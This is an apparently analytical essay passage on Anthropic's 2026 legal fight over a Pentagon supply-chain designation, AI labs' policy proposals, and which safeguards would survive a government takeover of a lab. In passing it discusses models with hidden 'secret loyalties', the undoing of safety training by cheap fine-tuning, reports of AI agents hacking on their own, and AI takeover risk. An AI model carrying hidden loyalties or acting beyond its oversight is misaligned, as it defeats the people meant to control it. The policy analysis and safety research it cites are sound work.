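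The D.C. Circuit was more lenient about procedure under section 4713. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority's finding, as Anthropic's lawyers presented it, that an earlier chance to respond "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. This reasoning would make procedural checks weakest against officials who have already made up their minds.

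### A win in one court and a loss in the other

The earlier model depended heavily on the chance that a rule would bind the state. Anthropic's experience suggests that this chance varies with the statute and the judges, and that a correct ruling may come too late. Lin issued the first injunction only 27 days after the announcements, suspending the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business before either had taken full effect.

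The separate designation under section 4713 stayed in force after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April, during the US war with Iran. MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the department obtained vital technology during a conflict. The department had given its units 180 days to remove Claude, which ended around 1 September, more than three weeks before the court's final ruling that month. If Anthropic had won, it would have been asking to return to systems that might already have been using a competitor's model.

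The government also benefited from using two statutes, because Anthropic had to win both cases to get its defence business back. A founder estimating her legal protection should therefore consider how many separate powers officials could use for the same purpose.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No further step was reported before December. Full appeals courts seldom agree to rehear a case, and unless this one does, the department can keep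 Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

The California judgment may not be final either. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It had already appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

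### What OpenAI accepted

On 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work that allowed use for all lawful purposes, the standard that Anthropic had rejected. Altman said that the contract also included two principles, human responsibility for the use of force and a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance, and that the department already reflected both in law and policy. OpenAI would provide its models only through the cloud and keep its own safety systems. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

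These terms sound close to Anthropic's limits, but they relied much more on existing law, which Amodei considered inadequate for limiting surveillance. In a staff memo published by The Information, he dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". It is hard to tell how much OpenAI gave up, because Amodei was criticizing a competitor that had just taken his customer, and outsiders have not seen the whole contract or how the department applies it.

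Altman also said he had asked the department to offer every lab the same terms. That was a gesture of support, but his agreement with the department made Anthropic's refusal less effective. If OpenAI had waited even a few weeks, the department would have had more reason to compromise, and perhaps also more reason to use the Defense Production Act.

### Support from employees, trade groups and former officials

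On 13 March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In California, 38 people who worked at major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing how people might misuse AI.

Many of the other supporters had little interest in protecting an AI company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, former national security officials, 149 former judges, and a group of Catholic theologians. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, joined another brief. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Cato Institute, which often disagree, also supported the company. The docket shows one brief for the government, by Joel Thayer of the America First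 Policy Institute. The former military leaders' support is the most telling, because they could be expected to sympathize with the department's need for reliable tools.

The trade groups were protecting their members. TechNet and three other technology associations supported Anthropic in both courts, and in the D.C. Circuit they filed their main brief as the Industry Trade Associations (2026). In California they described cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared that officials could do the same to them without findings or a fair process. ACT (2026), which represents smaller technology companies, stressed the burden on small businesses that supply software to the government. The associations were asking for a check on the state rather than neutral rules, and a company could agree with all their arguments and still sell its own products for surveillance.

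OpenAI, Google and xAI do not appear on the D.C. Circuit docket as companies. A lab can object through a trade group without naming itself, but this also lets it benefit from Anthropic's lawsuit while competing for the contract Anthropic lost. Employees took more personal risk than their companies did, although the employees did not control the contracts.

### Losing a customer and losing a company

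The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, about 0.2% of the $47 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic was approaching in May 2026. The company could easily have survived an ordinary cancellation, but it estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even at $2 billion, the punishment would have cost 20 times as much as losing a year of the contract.

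Most of that loss would have come from other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Some customers will probably remain cautious even though Hegseth's broadest ban is gone. Contractors still cannot use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance" of a covered contract, and National Law Review says it is unclear whether this includes a human resources tool that indirectly supports the work. Given that uncertainty, some contractors may find it easier to drop Anthropic completely.

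The D.C. Circuit majority doubted that the designation had harmed Anthropic's reputation much, because the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company. Neither court could observe what would have happened without the injunction. If Amazon and Google had obeyed Hegseth's first order, Anthropic might have lost the computing power it needs to operate, and a dispute with one customer could have destroyed the company.

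Anthropic's founders kept their votes, Amodei kept his job, and the company kept its model weights and could still refuse the two uses. It could also stop working with the department, and had offered to make that easier. An order under the Defense Production Act could have removed that option by forcing the company to supply Claude on the department's terms. After nationalization, the state would be both owner and customer, and the founders would have no product to withhold.

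By refusing, Amodei still controlled only what Anthropic did. A founder who cares mainly about her own company's conduct may think that was worth the lost revenue, but one who wants to prevent mass surveillance altogether would have gained little, because other suppliers were available.

The government also still wanted Anthropic's technology. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, and reports soon followed that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump had vowed never to do business with Anthropic again, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. Lin saw this as further evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The episode suggests that a strong new model can restore some of a controller's bargaining power faster than a lawsuit can. But a more valuable model can also make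 a takeover more tempting, as a high oil price can in the oil industry.

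## What AI companies and their leaders have asked for

Anthropic's two limits applied only to its own customers. AI companies have also asked for laws that would bind their competitors and the government, while offering officials shares, voluntary promises and political money. Several of these requests would leave a controller safer if the state took over her lab. But that doesn't show she made them for that reason, since most would also help her business or fit views she held before anyone threatened her lab.

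### Tests that every lab would have to pass

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency. It supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argued that this was no longer enough, because Mythos had shown that models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He wanted the government to treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Anthropic released a legislative proposal alongside the essay, with these main elements:

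- a qualified third party tests every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power;
- the tests cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse;
- the government can block a model that presents unacceptable risks in those four areas;
- developers protect their model weights, test their own security regularly and report incidents promptly.

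The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects.

The state would gain part of the authority over releases that labs now hold. Anthropic would get a published standard, and its rivals would face the same burden. A standard might be valuable to Anthropic because the Fable 5 restriction cost it two models over a danger that it and officials assessed differently. Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

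In the earlier model, a self-interested founder found it hardest to support a rule letting officials approve every release. Amodei's version would be easier for her to support because it covers only four risks. A founder who mainly feared state control would still have had good reason to ask for nothing beyond transparency rules.

OpenAI's position has changed more. In October 2025 it was lobbying for fewer guardrails, according to Investor.bg's *Докато се бори с конкуренцията от OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article based on CNBC's reporting. By June 2026 it was asking Congress for more safeguards, Lichtenberg reports, and in September it called for mandatory national regulation. In the meantime, officials had restricted its GPT-5.6 preview, and the public had heard repeated accounts of AI agents hacking on their own. Either of these, or the hope of replacing many state laws with one federal law,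 could have changed OpenAI's position.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further in September, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the labs and that the industry coordinate how fast it advances. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi concludes from the share prospectus that Anthropic will accept the evaluators even if its competitors don't, but won't slow down unless they do too.

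Embedded evaluators give the state less control than mandatory testing would, because they have no power to stop a release. The company gains credibility but gives up some secrecy, so a founder trying to hide a powerful model from the government would not invite them in. They could also make a takeover more likely, since a warning from inside a lab would be strong evidence for officials who wanted to intervene.

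### Limits on the state and on Anthropic

In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called for legal limits on AI-powered surveillance. He considered it illegitimate for a democracy to use AI for mass surveillance of its own people or for mass propaganda. He also named AI companies as a danger, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one.

The June essay turned the general concern into four proposals:

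- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A judge or legal review panel might control an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate oversight.
- The government should not use fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including for law enforcement.
- Agencies should no longer be able to buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk.
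- Anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government uses against them.

The last proposal is unusual because it would give citizens more power without reducing the state's. It would also benefit Anthropic in two ways. It would create demand for frontier models, which a ban on buying bulk data would not obviously do, and it would apply to organizations, including Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

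Amodei published the January essay about a month before Hegseth's ultimatum, but the department had been asking Anthropic to drop its restrictions since the autumn. The essay's date therefore doesn't show whether the dispute influenced him. But the contract terms had ruled out both uses from the start, so the limits did not begin as a response to a threatened takeover.

He asked for checks on companies as well as the state. In June he compared powerful AI companies with the East India Company, which governed territory, and wrote that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He named Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as one check on a company and said the industry should look for stronger ones.

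Anthropic has also tried to train its model, Claude, to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. In January 2026 it published this instruction in a new version of Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values it trains Claude to have. The constitution argues that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. If AI does the work of these soldiers and officials, that obstacle disappears unless the AI can refuse too. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can still hold the people involved to account, and whether they are acting openly.

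This is closer to a neutral rule than to a check on the state, because it covers officials, customers and Anthropic's own executives. The public gains a safeguard that doesn't depend on a court acting in time. The state gains no control, and the D.C. Circuit majority has since treated training a model to refuse tasks as manipulation that can justify excluding a supplier. Anthropic gains some protection against its own insiders and a reputation for restraint. But Anthropic writes the constitution and can revise it, and it covers only the company's mainline, general-access models, so a specialized model for a military customer could have different instructions.

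### Shares, promises and political money

Sam Altman's idea of giving the government 5% of the leading AI companies predates Sanders's call for 50%. Lichtenberg reports that Altman privately pitched officials on a government stake well before Sanders went public, and outlined a public wealth fund in April 2026. Altman later spoke to Sanders about how their plans overlapped.

A government stake would give the public a share of any profits and officials a financial interest in the companies' success. The companies would gain a shareholder with reasons to keep them in business. Lichtenberg calls a stake in OpenAI "a bailout in a blazer", pointing out that the company expects large losses for years.

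A rough calculation shows why fear of a larger loss could motivate the offer. Suppose an owner thinks that giving up 5% now would reduce the chance, from p to q, that Congress later takes 50%. The gift pays off when

50p > 5 + 50q

so the chance has to fall by more than ten percentage points. An owner who thought the gift would reduce the risk from 30% to 15% would gain from it. But the same offer would make sense to someone with no fear of Congress who wanted help with permits, chips or borrowing.

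Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and did not require any company to give up shares. The accord let the companies publicly show responsibility without taking on a legal duty, and it gave the administration promises that Clayton now intends to make them keep. It would become selective protection if officials treated the signatories more leniently than other developers.

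Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, has divided the labs. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for companies' voluntary cooperation with the federal government, which would help federal officials learn more about the models. Later that year Trump supported a ten-year block on state AI rules. Anthropic opposed it, and Congress dropped it from that year's main budget bill, Investor.bg reports.

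Preemption would leave federal officials as a lab's only regulators. That would suit a company on good terms with the president more than one he had just punished. It would not protect either company from a federal takeover, though a national law could also limit federal power.

Both companies' leaders have also put money into politics. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that wants lighter, nationally uniform rules. According to federal election filings, he and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump group.

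The donations to Public First Action and Leading the Future support policies that would affect the whole industry. A donation to one president's supporters is closer to selective protection, because he can favour the donor in return. Nothing in the filings shows that he did, and people also donate to politicians because they agree with them.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its share prospectus public on 26 October 2026, three weeks after Trump created the Super Intelligence Force. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they may include risks that their founders think are unlikely.

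Anthropic warned that its public positions on AI could bring investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company also listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, a possible return of export controls, and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Anthropic said it expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

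Anthropic warned investors that official hostility could drive away ordinary customers and partners as well as government agencies. Those agencies provide less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. SpaceX had also warned investors that it depended on good relations with US agencies, but it was mainly concerned about losing government business.

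Commentators disagree about how Anthropic's prospectus treats nationalization. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, puts "possible nationalization" in the heading of her section on political risks. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the prospectus may omit the risk of the government seizing control of the company. Both could be right if Anthropic disclosed a general risk of government control but not the particular method Porcaro describes.

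Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take them all for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and still choose the directors. At Anthropic, it might need to seize only the founders' Class F share and the trust's Class T share, neither of which has any claim to the company's profits. Porcaro thinks the compensation might then be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to sell its shares.

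The ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, so they would have to argue that the seizure had reduced their value. Porcaro thinks their case could be surprisingly weak. The directors of a public benefit corporation are already allowed to put its mission ahead of profit, and Anthropic had warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests. He accepts that the approach would be novel, that courts might be sceptical and that engineers could leave. The government would still need a legal basis for the seizure.

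OpenAI has a similar weakness, since a nonprofit with 26% of the shares can appoint the company's whole board. A structure that protects founders from investors can therefore make it easier for a government to take control.

### Altman on a government project

Altman made his remarks on nationalization during a public question-and-answer session on X, the weekend after OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) describes the session as a response to a growing backlash. Altman admitted that the "optics don't look good".

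He called nationalization unlikely and said that he had "of course" thought about it. Taken at face value, his remark that a government project might be the better way to build AGI expresses a preference for such a project, not a fear of it. When he made the remark, he had just taken a government contract and had good reason to sound friendly to the state.

In the same session, Altman said the government had not threatened OpenAI to get the deal, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". He also promised not to conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. This pledge is close to the private veto that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic, although Altman based it on his reading of the Constitution rather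 than company policy.

Futurism quotes an explanation from Casey Newton, co-host of the podcast *Hard Fork*. He thought Altman did not want the government to nationalize AI companies, at least not yet, and that Altman hoped a deal other labs could join would "release the pressure on the industry overall". This fits Altman's request that the department offer every lab the same terms. But Newton was guessing at Altman's motive, and the contract also gave OpenAI a customer that its rival had just lost. Internal messages from before the deal would be better evidence, especially if they discussed a government takeover.

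### Four explanations for the same conduct

Fear of state control, sincere concern about safety, commercial advantage and public relations can each explain most of this conduct. The table lists evidence that would favour one explanation over the others.

| Conduct | Fear of state control | Safety conviction | Commercial advantage | Public relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for mandatory tests | The company fights hardest for limits on the officials who decide | It still supports them after one delays its own model | It seeks details that cost rivals more | It loses interest when Congress drafts penalties |
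| Outside evaluators | It bars them from talking to officials | It lets them publish unwelcome findings | It admits them only if rivals do | It chooses them and edits their reports |
| Limits on surveillance | It first asked for them after a threat | It gives up sales and accepts limits on companies too | It drops them for a large enough contract | It publishes essays but does not lobby |
| Claude's rules on seizing power | They restrain officials but not the company | They also apply to models used inside the company | Large customers can have them removed | The company does not test whether Claude follows them |
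| Offer of shares | Internal papers discuss it as an alternative to a takeover | The shares carry powers over safety | The company asks for loans or permits in return | The offer stays vague |
| White House Accord | The company signed after a private threat | It does more than it promised | It asks for easier treatment than companies that did not sign | Nothing changes inside the lab |
| Federal preemption | The company also wants limits on federal power | The national law is stricter than the state laws | The national law is weaker | The company drops the idea when it becomes unpopular |
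| Political donations | Money goes to opponents of a takeover in both parties | It supports candidates whose rules would cost the donor | It supports candidates who oppose costly rules | It supports popular causes unrelated to AI |

In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, answers that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, while Anthropic was catching up, and after it had taken the lead. This counts against the idea that he began to support regulation only once he had a position to protect.

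This doesn't settle the matter, because a company that is behind can also gain from rules that slow the leader. Anthropic also asked for stricter rules as its position improved. It asked for transparency in 2025, when OpenAI's valuation was more than twice its own, and for binding tests in 2026. Amodei attributes the change to evidence from Mythos. To tell whether the reason was that evidence or commercial advantage, we would need to see whether Anthropic still wanted the tests after one had blocked its best model.

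The cost to smaller competitors is also disputed. Amodei cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that spare small companies, since some provisions apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that startups reject the claim that these thresholds free them from higher compliance costs. If the startups are right, Anthropic gains an advantage over them, whether or not it sought one.

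Anthropic accepted evaluators without waiting for its rivals, which is some evidence of conviction, though the evidence will be stronger once the evaluators have published something the company dislikes. Anthropic also refuses to slow down alone, which fits its commercial interest. thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A sincere believer in safety could also refuse to slow down alone, on the theory that a careful lab has to stay at the frontier to influence the others. That theory is hard to test because acting on it also helps the business.

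The surveillance limits provide stronger evidence, because Amodei refused to drop them even though he knew the penalty might go well beyond one lost contract. Commercial advantage alone does not explain that choice well. Reputation might explain part of it, since some customers and many AI researchers admire a company that refuses such work.

Public relations is also a poor explanation for Amodei's warnings. In June he rejected the popular industry view that AI needs better marketing, and said people worried because the risks were real. His statements before the share sale are harder to interpret. thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, as a company trying to attract investors might. But Anthropic still warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", perhaps partly because omitting the warning could have exposed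 it to lawsuits.

There is little direct evidence that fear of nationalization drove any of these acts. Altman has discussed nationalization in public, but he has not given it as a reason for the share offer or the Pentagon agreement. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* does not mention it. He might have left it out to avoid suggesting it to officials, but he also wrote there that the most powerful AI systems might soon resemble nuclear materials and need more aggressive regulation. The US government took ownership of all fissionable material in 1946, so a founder mainly concerned with avoiding a takeover would probably have chosen another comparison.

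Anthropic's share structure is further evidence against fear as the main motive. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says the company will issue the founders' controlling share just before the public sale. The company chose this after the Pentagon dispute, the Fable 5 restriction and months of public talk about nationalization. The share will protect the founders well against outside investors, but it will also put half the control of the company in a single share that a government might be able to take cheaply.

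## Rules that could survive a transfer from company to government

The founders' controlling share at Anthropic would give control to whoever acquired it, and other safeguards may also work differently once someone else runs the lab. They can be compared by asking who could remove each one once the state took over, how quickly, and who would notice.

This table applies that transfer test to a case where Congress authorizes the government to buy a whole lab. The answers are inferences from how each safeguard works.

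| Safeguard | Who could remove it | How quickly | Who would notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' votes and trusts | The new owner | The same day | Everyone, because the purchase is public |
| Usage terms | The new owner | The same day | Perhaps only staff who handle the contracts |
| Rules trained into a model | Engineers who hold the weights | Probably days or weeks | Those engineers, and outsiders who can still test the model |
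| Outside audits under contract | The new owner | The same day | The auditors, who may have to keep it secret |
| Statutes that cover the government | Congress and the president, or officials who ignore them | Months to repeal, no time to ignore | The public if Congress repeals them, perhaps nobody if officials ignore them |
| Access divided among institutions | The new owner, unless the institutions hold their own copies | Hours for online access, much longer for copies | Every institution that loses access |

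### Shares, trusts and contracts

A trust or a founder's share restrains a company through votes, and those votes pass to the buyer. A public-benefit purpose in the company's charter may be more durable, but in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting it. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. If a government bought 51% of the company, the remaining shareholders could still sue, but if it bought every share, nobody could.

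In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes using share ownership to prevent a government takeover. One or more companies would develop AGI under a government's regulations, and people all over the world could invest in them. His example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class, while the company might reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom thinks political and economic elites who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose expropriation.

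He expects the host government to be tempted anyway. AGI companies might earn enormous profits, become central to national security and get the blame for job losses, without employing as many voters as defence contractors do. He therefore suggests further protection:

- leaders pledge not to nationalize the company or impose confiscatory taxes, ideally in laws and treaties;
- the company keeps some data centres, model weights and other intellectual property abroad, as oil and mining companies do in unstable countries;
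- several foreign countries hold cryptographic keys that can shut down its American data centres.

The last of these works by requiring regular signed messages. Suppose nine countries hold keys and the data centres run only while they receive messages from at least four of them. Any six countries, two thirds of the total, could then halt the company by withholding their messages, but five or fewer could not, because at least four messages would still arrive.

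These measures would help deter a takeover, but most would be useless after one. The private shareholders would be gone, and the government would have broken its pledges. The foreign keys would work only until officials replaced the locking mechanism, and the foreign data centres might hold a model that soon became outdated. A lab that gave other countries an off switch for American computers would also give Washington a strong reason to seize it early. Bostrom mostly leaves it to governments to set rules for how companies and governments may use AGI, so a founder could obtain every protection on Bostrom's list and there could still be no law against mass surveillance.

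Usage terms would end even sooner, since a contract needs two parties and the state would be on both sides. Promises to outside customers might last longer, but if the state broke them, the customers would probably get only damages, because American courts seldom order the federal government to perform a contract.

### Rules trained into a model

A model trained to refuse a task would still refuse it immediately after a government takeover. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, warns that officials who break the law could use AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves and would not refuse, leak the plan or fear prosecution as human helpers might. Claude's constitution raises the same concern about people who seize power.

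O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents for government and other high-stakes settings so that they refuse to break important laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the person in charge orders it. Older proposals involved translating a few laws into computer code. Current models can read laws in ordinary language, so developers could train them to follow a much wider range. The law would impose duties directly on the agents without necessarily giving them rights. A legislature could also require proof that an agent follows the law before the government may use it.

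Most of the content of a law-following rule would come from legislatures and courts, whereas Anthropic writes Claude's constitution itself. A new government owner would find it awkward to explain why its models needed to break the law. But this rule covers less, because a law-following agent would still help with bulk analysis of purchased data, which is legal but which Amodei wanted to end.

Someone also has to decide what the law is when people disagree. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department approved interrogation methods that many other lawyers considered torture. An agent that accepted every such opinion would offer little protection, but one that overruled government lawyers would be making legal judgments that no one appointed it to make. It might do better to refuse only clear violations and refer harder cases to someone independent of the official giving the order.

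The main weakness of trained rules is that the next owner can train them away. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Newer models may be harder to change from outside, but a government that owned the lab would have the weights and perhaps the engineers who trained them. Those engineers might refuse to remove the rules, or resign. Outsiders would learn about the change only if someone told them or they could still test the model.

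A government would have its own reasons to keep checks for secret loyalties, which are instilled through hidden training and make a model serve a particular person. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, includes secret loyalties among the ways a small group, such as company executives or a head of state and his allies, might use AI to seize power. Davidson and colleagues recommend that independent experts examine the models, their training data and the code that produced them.

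Officials taking over a lab would want to know whether its founder had made the model secretly loyal to her, and the founder would later want to know whether officials had made it loyal to a president. The same type of inspection would help both. Once officials were satisfied about the founder, they might stop letting outsiders inspect the model, so a law requiring repeated inspections would have to be in place before the takeover.

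### Boards and inspectors

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has already brought AGI development under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should. The paper aims to keep such a project from losing control of its models or letting people misuse them, and to ensure that the project remains able to stop.

A civilian board of technical experts would have binding authority from Congress. Before each major step, the staff would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The project would need the approval of a supermajority of the board:

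- before it starts training a large model;
- after the main training, before it refines the model for use;
- before anyone inside the project uses the model;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

Stopping work would be much easier than resuming it. A junior engineer could pause a training run through one designated colleague, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. Staff could have a representative bring their objections anonymously to a panel that had to resolve the dispute. A risk-monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each step.

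The board would also approve red lines on how much authority AI systems could have over the project's own research. If automated research made development 30 times faster, for example, Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review the work done in a given period. She therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up.

She models the board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. If an AGI board copied this and needed four votes for approval, one party's members could not approve a model alone. But Congress would have to require four votes even when seats were vacant. Otherwise a president could remove two opponents, leave their seats empty and get unanimous approval from the other three.

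That danger is realistic. In June 2025 President Trump removed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse also uses as a model, before his term ended. She also suggests a special inspector general, an official who investigates a government programme from inside. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

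People would quickly notice an attack on such a watchdog, but a court might do little about it. An auditor who also reported to Congress would be harder to silence than one who reported only to the president.

Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety because she doesn't want a few experts deciding national strategy. As a result, the board would have no clear authority to object if a president wanted to use an approved model against political opponents. She lists an internal coup among the emergencies the project should plan for, and says the response might include a shutdown or military intervention, but she leaves the wider problem of concentrated power to others.

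### Laws that include the government

A statute is harder to remove than any company rule, but it may not apply after a takeover. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court confirmed its presumption that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government. If Congress forbade any "person" to train a powerful model without independent tests, the rule would bind a private lab but might not bind the same lab after a federal agency took it over.

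State laws have a similar problem. The Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920) that Maryland could not require a federal mail driver to get a state driving licence, so California and New York would probably struggle to apply their AI safety laws to a lab run by federal employees. A founder who wants these protections to last should ask Congress to name federal agencies and their contractors in the law.

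Penalties also need rewriting, because a fine on a state-owned lab mostly moves public money between accounts. Personal penalties for officials or court orders to stop a programme would have more effect, but someone has to be able to bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their communications. A ban on secret AI surveillance would therefore need an inspector with access to the records, or a rule that lets people sue without first proving that officials watched them.

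### Access for more than one institution

Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies train models to refuse to help with coups, put similar limits in government contracts, and secure their systems even against their own senior executives. They say companies should also tell outsiders what their models can do and how the companies are using their computing power. They want governments to require all this by law and to build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature.

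Davidson and colleagues also recommend that several suppliers provide military AI, and that no single person command enough of it to carry out a coup. If Congress, the courts and the companies had access to models about as capable as the president's, they would have a better chance of detecting and resisting misuse.

If Congress can use a model only through the lab's own servers, a new government owner could cut off that access as quickly as Anthropic switched off Fable 5. An institution with its own copy of the weights and enough computing power could keep running the model. But each extra copy is another target for thieves, and the institution couldn't use its copy to learn what a newer model does.

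Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests a version of this for competing labs. The leader would have to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold every year, the buyers would be about a year behind. Models that old might be enough to inspect last year's decisions, but not to keep up with an AI that was rapidly improving itself.

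### One project or several

A government that took over all the leading labs would also have to decide whether to merge them. Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that a single Western AGI project would probably be worse than several because it would concentrate too much power.

With a single project, there would be no rival lab with the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing or find a hidden loyalty. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, leaving everyone else relatively weaker. It would also be more closely tied to the president. Its designers could write in checks and require it to sell access, but it could abandon these policies more easily than a company can escape its competitors. Forethought asks what would make the project obey such rules once it was extremely powerful.

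The effect on China is less clear. Combining all American computing power might increase the US lead and leave more time for safety work. But China could respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. A merged US project might also be slower and more bureaucratic. Forethought thinks one project would be harder to steal from but would attract more serious attacks.

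Supporters of a public project have a strong argument in reply that it would be safer. If each of five labs had an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the annual chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. One careful project would keep it at 2%. A lab that finds a dangerous capability may also be afraid to stop while its competitors continue. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious competitor was overtaking it. A government project could apply one set of limits to everyone in the country.

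The real risks would not be fully independent, because labs use similar methods and could make the same mistake. A merged project with five times the computing power might also reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Still, the general point holds if the public project would stop when its rules required it to.

Security is the other strong argument. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that no AI company then met even the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. That level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Belfield proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, with frontier training at heavily protected sites. He thinks this could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or a single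 country.

Forethought answers that the government could provide or require strong security at several labs, which would make security a weaker reason to merge them. It admits that it lacks expertise in this area, and that its conclusion could also change if regulation failed to control racing or if someone designed a single project with reliable checks. It puts the risk of an AI takeover at under 10%, lower than many people do, so concentrated human power matters more in its comparison. Someone who thought misaligned AI was the greater danger could accept most of its reasoning and still want a single project.

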